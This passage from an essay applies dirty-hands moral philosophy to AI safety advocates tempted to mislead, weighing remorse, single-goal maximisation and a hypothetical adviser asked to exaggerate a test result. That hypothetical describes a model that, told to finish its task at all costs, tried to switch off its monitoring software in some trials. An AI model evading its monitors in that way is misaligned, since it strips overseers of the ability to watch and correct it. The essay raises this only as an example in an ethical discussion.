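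Hall is sceptical of teaching the theory to citizens instead, so that they understand how hard politics is and judge their leaders more fairly. He thinks citizens protect themselves from abuses of power partly by being suspicious, and that many politicians would be delighted if they were less so. He also doubts that citizens can use the theory to judge leaders afterwards. To tell a justified wrong from an ordinary one, they would need to know what the alternatives were, and governments rarely let them see enough of the evidence.

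Hall accepts that a leader could conceivably have to do something terrible. If that happens, the leader will need some way to understand what she has done, and Walzer's account may serve her better than the assurance that she did nothing wrong. But she can be grateful for that account afterwards and still distrust anyone who recites it to her before she acts.

Hall limits his argument to violence and force and takes no position on shabbier acts, such as deals with unpleasant people. AI safety advocates mostly face temptations to mislead or manipulate, so applying his argument to them extends it. The extension seems reasonable, because advocates constantly hear that time is short, and someone who believes she is saving the world has an even grander role to play than a minister does.

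### Real and displayed remorse

In *Tragic-Remorse* (2005), Stephen de Wijze describes an emotion that he thinks people who dirty their hands should feel. Someone who feels tragic remorse thinks that she made the right choice, but that she violated another person in making it and is morally worse for it. She wants to explain herself to the people she wronged and repair what she can. Unlike someone who feels ordinary remorse, she doesn't think that she should have acted differently. Tragic remorse also differs from what Williams called agent-regret, the distress of someone who causes a terrible harm without being at fault, and from the regret of a father who promised to take his child to the park but has to look after someone who is very ill. The father can take the child another day, which leaves him little to make up for.

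De Wijze holds that politicians get dirty hands because of other people's evil. This makes tragic remorse risky for the founder of an AI company. If he blames reckless rivals for making him hurry and feels only tragic remorse, he will overlook his own part in starting the race, for which ordinary remorse might be more appropriate.

Anguish can be a sign of good character, since a person who understands how her choices harm other people will often be upset. But Dorfman's torturers lost sleep too, and this did not show that the torture was necessary or stop them from doing it again. Public displays of anguish are even weaker evidence. Tillyris cites the historian Tony Judt, who complained that people now expect political leaders to have the right feelings and to display them. A politician who knows this can display those feelings whenever they are expected. Doing so may even make the next wrong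 easier, if she and her supporters come to think that her suffering atones for it.

A lack of visible anguish does not prove much either. The political theorist David Runciman, whom Hall quotes, says that Weber wanted politicians neither to hide their dirty hands nor to parade them. What a person does next is more useful evidence. If she goes to the people she wronged and works harder to avoid the same choice next time, her remorse is probably real. If a chief executive regrets the same kind of deal three years in a row but changes nothing that led to it, his regret serves as an excuse. Readers can at least check Carlsmith's published misgivings about working at Anthropic, because he said in advance what might make him leave.

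### The danger of a single goal

A person can be modest and feel real remorse but still go badly wrong by caring about only one thing. Holden Karnofsky warned effective altruists of this in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which he called a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists disagree deeply about what doing the most good means, and they cannot reliably measure it. Karnofsky thought most of them avoided the danger because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, not because the movement's ideas protected them.

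One of Karnofsky's examples is that it is unclear whether utilitarianism requires honesty when a lie would raise more money for an excellent charity. He imagined that 80% of the utilitarians in the movement thought it did and 20% thought it did not. He expected this to produce an unusually dishonest community, in which honesty might no longer work so well even for the 80%. Outsiders would also find the community hard to deal with. If a legislator met five of these utilitarians at random, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was willing to deceive him, and he would not know which.

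Karnofsky also thought that someone who derived every decision from a single goal would probably be a bad friend. He had noticed people in some circles showing off how extreme and self-sacrificing they were prepared to be, which looks a lot like vanity.

The warning applies to AI safety advocates too, because nobody can measure how far a particular lie or lawsuit changes the risk of human extinction. Advocates might think they are exempt because preventing extinction is a much clearer goal than doing the most good. But an advocate who puts everything else aside to prevent extinction also loses the ordinary standards, such as keeping promises and being fair to opponents, that might have alerted her to a mistake.

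One reader of the essay thought effective altruists might be more likely to forget what matters than to become fanatics, because most of the pressure on them comes from wanting to be liked, to live normal lives, and not to embarrass one another. This is probably true of most of them, but a movement with thousands of moderate members can still be badly harmed by one person like Sam Bankman-Fried. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky said he would be less reassuring if he were writing the essay again.

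### The adviser and the test result

Ruth, an imaginary adviser, works for a legislator who is sponsoring a bill to require independent tests of powerful AI models. A government laboratory has run 150 trials of a new model, telling it each time to finish its task at all costs. In 3 of the trials (2%), the model tried to switch off the software monitoring it. The night before the vote, the sponsor asks Ruth to write in a briefing that the model "regularly" does this. He says that otherwise one undecided colleague will vote no and the bill will fail. Ruth believes the law would make a catastrophe less likely.

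Weber would want Ruth to look beyond the next day's vote. Suppose her colleague has a 30% chance of voting yes if he reads the true figure and a 60% chance if he reads the exaggeration. If she exaggerates, there is also a 25% chance that a journalist will compare the briefing with the laboratory's report and the law will collapse. Exaggerating then gives a 45% chance of a lasting law, compared with 30% if she is honest. But the legislature will vote on two more AI bills next year, each with a 40% chance of passing, or 10% if there has been a scandal. Over all three bills, Ruth can expect 1.1 laws whether she exaggerates or not, and if the chance of exposure is higher than 25%, she will do better by being honest. Weber would blame her if she exaggerated because she liked the idea of being the person who saved the law, or if she refused without considering what might happen if it failed.

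If Hall's argument extends to lies, he would praise her for doubting the sponsor, who badly wants to win and may not have tried hard to find another way. She could ring the undecided colleague and ask what is bothering him. She could also explain the true figure better. If companies gave a model like this the same instruction 10,000 times a day, a 2% rate would mean 200 attempts a day to switch off the monitoring. She should add that 150 trials are too few to be sure of the rate, which could be below 1% or above 5%. Karnofsky would worry if she had come to care only about the law, and no longer about anything else, such as the laboratory's staff, whose work she is about to misrepresent.

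Suppose none of this changes the colleague's mind. Walzer might then want her to exaggerate, but only if the law would prevent something far worse than the lie, and it is hard to be confident that one testing law would. He would also want her to hate doing it. Williams would value her reluctance whatever she decided, because the sponsor will probably ask her for something else next month, with less reason.

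Tillyris would care less about her distress than about her skill. He might praise an experienced adviser who exaggerated calmly, kept quiet about it and started work on the next bill. He would probably blame one who exaggerated and then, unable to bear the guilt, confessed to a journalist, because she would have lied and still lost the law.

De Wijze would blame the calm adviser. If Ruth exaggerates, he would expect her to feel tragic remorse and to explain herself to the colleague and the laboratory. But making amends is harder after a lie like hers than after most other wrongs. A politician who made a corrupt bargain over school contracts can later compensate the honest builders and keep the office he won. Ruth owes the colleague a chance to vote on the facts. If she tells him the truth before the vote, the lie achieves nothing, and if she waits until the law is safe, he will have lost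 that chance.
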